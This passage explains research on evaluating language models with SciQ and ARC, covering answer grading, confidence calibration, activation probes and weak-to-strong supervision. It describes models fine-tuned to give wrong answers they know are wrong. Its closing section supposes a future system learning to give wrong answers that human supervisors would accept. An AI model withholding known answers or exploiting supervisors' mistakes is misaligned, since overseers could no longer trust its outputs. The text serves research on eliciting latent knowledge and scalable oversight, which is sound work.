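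The model they tested was UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion parameters that had trained on many question sets. Its multiple-choice scores come from before it trained on ARC-DA, and its free-answer scores from after it trained on both forms of the questions:

| Test | Without retrieved text | With retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 86.8% | 92.6% |
| Multiple choice, corrected for guessing | 82.4% | 90.1% |
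| Free answers, rated by crowd workers | 75% | 81% |
| Free answers, graded by one of the researchers | 78.7% | 85.9% |
| Free answers, F1 | 55.4% | 61.4% |

The model scored about 12 points lower without the answer options, according to the crowd workers' ratings. But Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues estimate that even perfect answers would score only about 90%, because these raters sometimes make mistakes. The researcher's own grades are higher, and the multiple-choice scores include lucky guesses. With the researcher's grades and a correction for guessing, the drop is about 4 points. This comparison is rough because the researcher gave partial credit and graded the 338 validation questions, while the other rows cover the 1,397 test questions.

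UnifiedQA could therefore produce most of the answers it could recognise, at least for questions that have a clear answer when the options are not shown. The result provides little evidence about the 62% of ARC that the researchers removed.

### Grading free answers with a language model

The best model's F1 score was about 20 points lower than the score crowd workers gave it, largely because F1 is low for correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. Researchers can now give another language model the question, the official answer and the model's free-form answer, and ask whether the two answers match.

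*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* tests this on competition mathematics, where software can check the answers exactly. It measures agreement with the software on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| How the answers were graded | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice version of the same problems | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters), without the official answer | 0.72 |
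| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters), with the official answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3, with the official answer | 0.98 |

A small model with the official answer was a much better grader than a very large one without it, because comparing two answers is easier than solving the problem. The multiple-choice test agreed poorly mainly because the tested model often picked the right option for problems it could not solve without the options. The gap between recognising and producing answers was much larger here than on ARC-DA, perhaps because a list of options can let a model skip a calculation but cannot supply a fact it doesn't know.

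On two harder sets of academic questions, recent models agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with one another. The study did not include SciQ or ARC. On SciQ, a grading model would need instructions on whether to accept "air sacs", a correct description of the alveoli, or require the scientific term.

### Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it rates 90% likely to be correct, about 90% should be correct. Suppose a model answers 20 questions:

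| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.10 |

The usual summary, expected calibration error, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

(10/20) × 0.20 + (10/20) × 0.10 = 0.15

A low error does not make the confidence useful. This model got 12 of the 20 right, so if it had reported 60% every time, its error would have been zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such a model gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

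Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, gave five chatbots 1,000 SciQ questions without options. They estimated confidence in two ways. One was to ask each question ten times and take the share of replies that gave the most common answer. The other was to have the model state a probability with its answer, either for a single guess or for each of four guesses, in which case they used the guess with the highest probability. These are the calibration errors on SciQ:

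| Model | Ten replies | One guess with a probability | Four guesses with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that the probabilities a model states are usually better calibrated than those estimated from its repeated replies. On SciQ, this advantage depends heavily on asking for four guesses. With one guess, stated probabilities had only slightly lower error for the two GPT models and higher error for both versions of Claude.

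Asking for four guesses seems mostly to have made the models less overconfident across all their answers. Their probabilities did not separate right answers from wrong ones much better. On a measure of this separation where 1 is best, GPT-4 scored 0.843 with one guess and 0.815 with four. Rescaling all of GPT-4's single-guess probabilities by one fitted number cut their error from 0.201 to 0.084 without any further guesses.

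Some of the apparent overconfidence on SciQ may come from ambiguous questions or poor grading. Each question has only one official answer, and GPT-3.5 graded whether a model's answer meant the same thing. If it rejected a correct answer like "air sacs", a model that was rightly confident would have looked overconfident. GPT-4's single-guess error was only 0.024 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, so its high error on SciQ may be partly due to the dataset or its grading.

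### Newer results on confidence

Later work suggests that training a model to be a chatbot causes much of the problem. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) repeatedly samples a model's answers and groups them by meaning. For base models that answer immediately, the share of samples in the largest group was close to the model's accuracy, even for models with a billion parameters or fewer. Some kinds of further training disrupted this match, as did writing out the reasoning on mathematics problems.

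*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but raised calibration error by 13.1. Formatting the question as a chat added another 2.7 points of calibration error.

The probabilities that models state for their answers remain unreliable. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), which covers science questions, instruction-tuned models gave most answers high ratings, and the ratings did not correlate with accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-oss reasoning models did somewhat better on difficult questions. However, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between reasoning and instruction-tuned models on SciQ and two trivia sets, possibly because short factual questions need little reasoning.

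The wording of the request also matters. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which uses SciQ, tried ten prompts that ask for a probability before choosing one as its baseline. A model's 95% rating for "alveoli" is therefore little evidence by itself. The tester also needs to know how often the model is right when the same prompt produces that rating.

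### Reading answers from a model's activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read something from these numbers, such as whether a proposed answer is true. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results together and converts the sum to a probability:

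P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)))

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and b is a constant. If a model had only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and b = 0, the sum would be 2.5 and the probability 0.92. The researcher finds the weights from examples whose answers are known, without changing the language model.

To test whether a probe can find an answer that a model does not give, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers to questions it could get right. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made such models by fine-tuning. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. The researchers used eight base models and 12 sets of questions, including SciQ.

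Each SciQ prompt included the name, the support passage, the question and a proposed answer, and the model had to reply yes or no. Bob's rule was to reply yes whenever the proposed answer appeared in the passage. If the passage about the lungs mentions alveoli but not respiratory sacs, Alice and Bob give the same replies. Their replies differ only when a distractor appears in the passage or the right answer is missing from it.

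The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice's name and tried them on prompts with Bob's. They measured a probe by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. They then calculated the share of the gap between Bob's behaviour and Alice's that the probe recovered, much as Hase and colleagues did with easy and hard examples. The floor of this gap is the score of a probe trained on Bob's replies, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. These are the results for the method that did best on average:

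| Test with Bob's name in the prompt | SciQ | Average over all sets |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 77% | 89% |
| Hard questions, after training the probe on easy ones | 40% | 75% |

On average, the probes recovered most of the truth when the models' replies did not. The other six methods recovered 26% to 47% of the gap on SciQ's hard questions.

The weaker SciQ results do not show that the models no longer encoded the right answers. In the test on all questions, SciQ's floor was 0.92 because Bob's rule often gives the correct reply. The ceiling can't be above 1, so the gap between them was at most 0.08, and a small error in either would change the percentage a great deal. Mallen and colleagues list SciQ among three datasets on which the models did not behave very differently for Alice and Bob.

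The prompts include the passage, so a probe may also pick up an answer that the model has only just read. A closed-book version would need a different faulty rule, because Bob's rule depends on the passage.

More generally, a probe may find a pattern that the model does not use. The researchers tested this by altering the activations along each probe's direction and checking whether the replies changed. Directions found by logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a probe's weights, affected the replies much less than a simpler direction, the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. An accurate probe is therefore good evidence that the information is present, but weaker evidence that the model uses it to answer.

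*Inside-Out* (2025) looks for the same kind of gap in models not trained to give wrong answers. It compares how well two kinds of score rank right answers above wrong ones: external scores, which use only what can be observed from outside the model, such as an answer's probability, and internal scores, which use its activations. Across three models, the internal score measured more knowledge than any external score, with an average relative gap of 40%. A model might therefore write "respiratory sacs" even though the internal score ranks "alveoli" higher. The study used other factual questions, so the size of this gap on SciQ and ARC is unknown.

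### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Another way to look for unstated knowledge is to train a strong model on answers from a weaker one. If the strong model becomes more accurate than the answers it was trained on, the extra accuracy must come largely from what it already knew. OpenAI researchers proposed this as a small-scale version of a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

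Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used 22 sets of language tasks, including SciQ. They turned each multiple-choice question into a judgement about one proposed answer, so guessing scores 50%. For SciQ, the prompt has the question and the proposed answer but no passage. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels, and have it label new questions.
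2. Train a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it can do.

The researchers again calculate the gap recovered, with the supervisor's accuracy as the floor and the score from step 3 as the ceiling. Students almost always did better than their supervisors, and the largest often recovered more than half the gap. The paper hides the names of the question sets in its graphs, so it gives no separate result for SciQ, but two later studies do. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used Alibaba's Qwen models as students, as did *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025):

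| Study | Supervisor and student | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | GPT-2 and Qwen-14B | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 46% |
| Lang and colleagues | Qwen-1.8B and Qwen-14B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 45% |
| *How to Mitigate Overfitting* | Qwen-1.8B and Qwen-14B | 83.8% | 88.6% | 93.5% | 49% |
| *How to Mitigate Overfitting* | Qwen-1.8B and Qwen-7B | 83.8% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 56% |

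GPT-2 mislabelled more than a third of the proposed answers, but a student model trained on its labels got 78% right. The same student could reach 93% when trained on correct labels, so GPT-2's labels brought out only part of what it could do.

One reason is that the student also learns some of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing each weak label with the student's own current judgement:

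target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's judgement, rounded to 0 or 1

If the supervisor gives "respiratory sacs" a 0.7 probability of being right and the student currently judges it wrong, then with α = 0.5 the target is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35, so the student now trains towards rejecting the answer. Training on these mixed targets raised the median gap recovered over the 22 sets from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. In the study by Lang and colleagues, it raised the SciQ score of the student trained by GPT-2 from 77.9% to 82.2%.

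EleutherAI found that student models trained on labels from weaker models outperformed those weaker models on all 21 question sets that left room for improvement, including both versions of SciQ. Mixing in the student's own predictions helped on 16 of the 21, which is only weak evidence of a general benefit for models of that size. Using probes to correct or filter the weaker models' labels mostly made results worse.

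Lang and colleagues trained the student to estimate how likely it is to know the answer to a question. When the estimate was above 80%, they replaced the weak label with the student's own answer. This raised the score to 83.3% with GPT-2 as supervisor and 90.6% with Qwen-1.8B. The method has an advantage over plain weak supervision, because the student learns to make these estimates from another question set with correct answers. They used ARC for this, but a set of everyday reading questions worked equally well, so the gain probably did not come from extra practice at science.

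The model's estimate of its chance of judging a proposed answer correctly may partly reflect whether that answer is true. In the published examples, all three with low estimates propose a wrong answer, and all three with estimates of 99.6% propose a right one. In one of the low examples, the model gave itself only a 12.7% chance of correctly judging "respiratory sacs" as an answer to the alveoli question. The wrong answers are near misses, such as "acid snow" for acid rain, so they may also be harder to judge, and six examples are too few to separate the two explanations.

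### Why results on known facts may not carry over

School science questions suit these experiments because their answers are known. Researchers need an answer key to train the supervisor, measure the highest accuracy the student can reach, and check which of the two is right when they disagree. They also need one to measure a probe's accuracy.

The advantage is also the main weakness. Burns and colleagues give SciQ as an example of a task whose questions, or very similar ones, probably appeared in their models' training data. A student model trained on many texts that call the sacs in the lungs alveoli needs little help to judge that answer correctly. It could be much harder to draw out knowledge that a future system has worked out for itself and that no person has written down.

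The supervisors' mistakes may also be unrealistically easy to ignore. A student has no particular reason to be good at predicting GPT-2's errors, and larger students in the OpenAI experiments copied their supervisors' errors less. But language models learn from so much human writing that a future system might predict very well which wrong answers a human supervisor would accept. Training could then teach it to give those answers.

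Results on a less factual task support this caution. When the OpenAI team trained models to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Methods may improve quickly, since *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes AI agents that outperform human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model on a weaker one's labels. Someone would still have to check the result on questions that people cannot answer. EleutherAI points out that such a check requires a source of truth more reliable than the supervision. SciQ provides one, but there may not be one for these harder questions.
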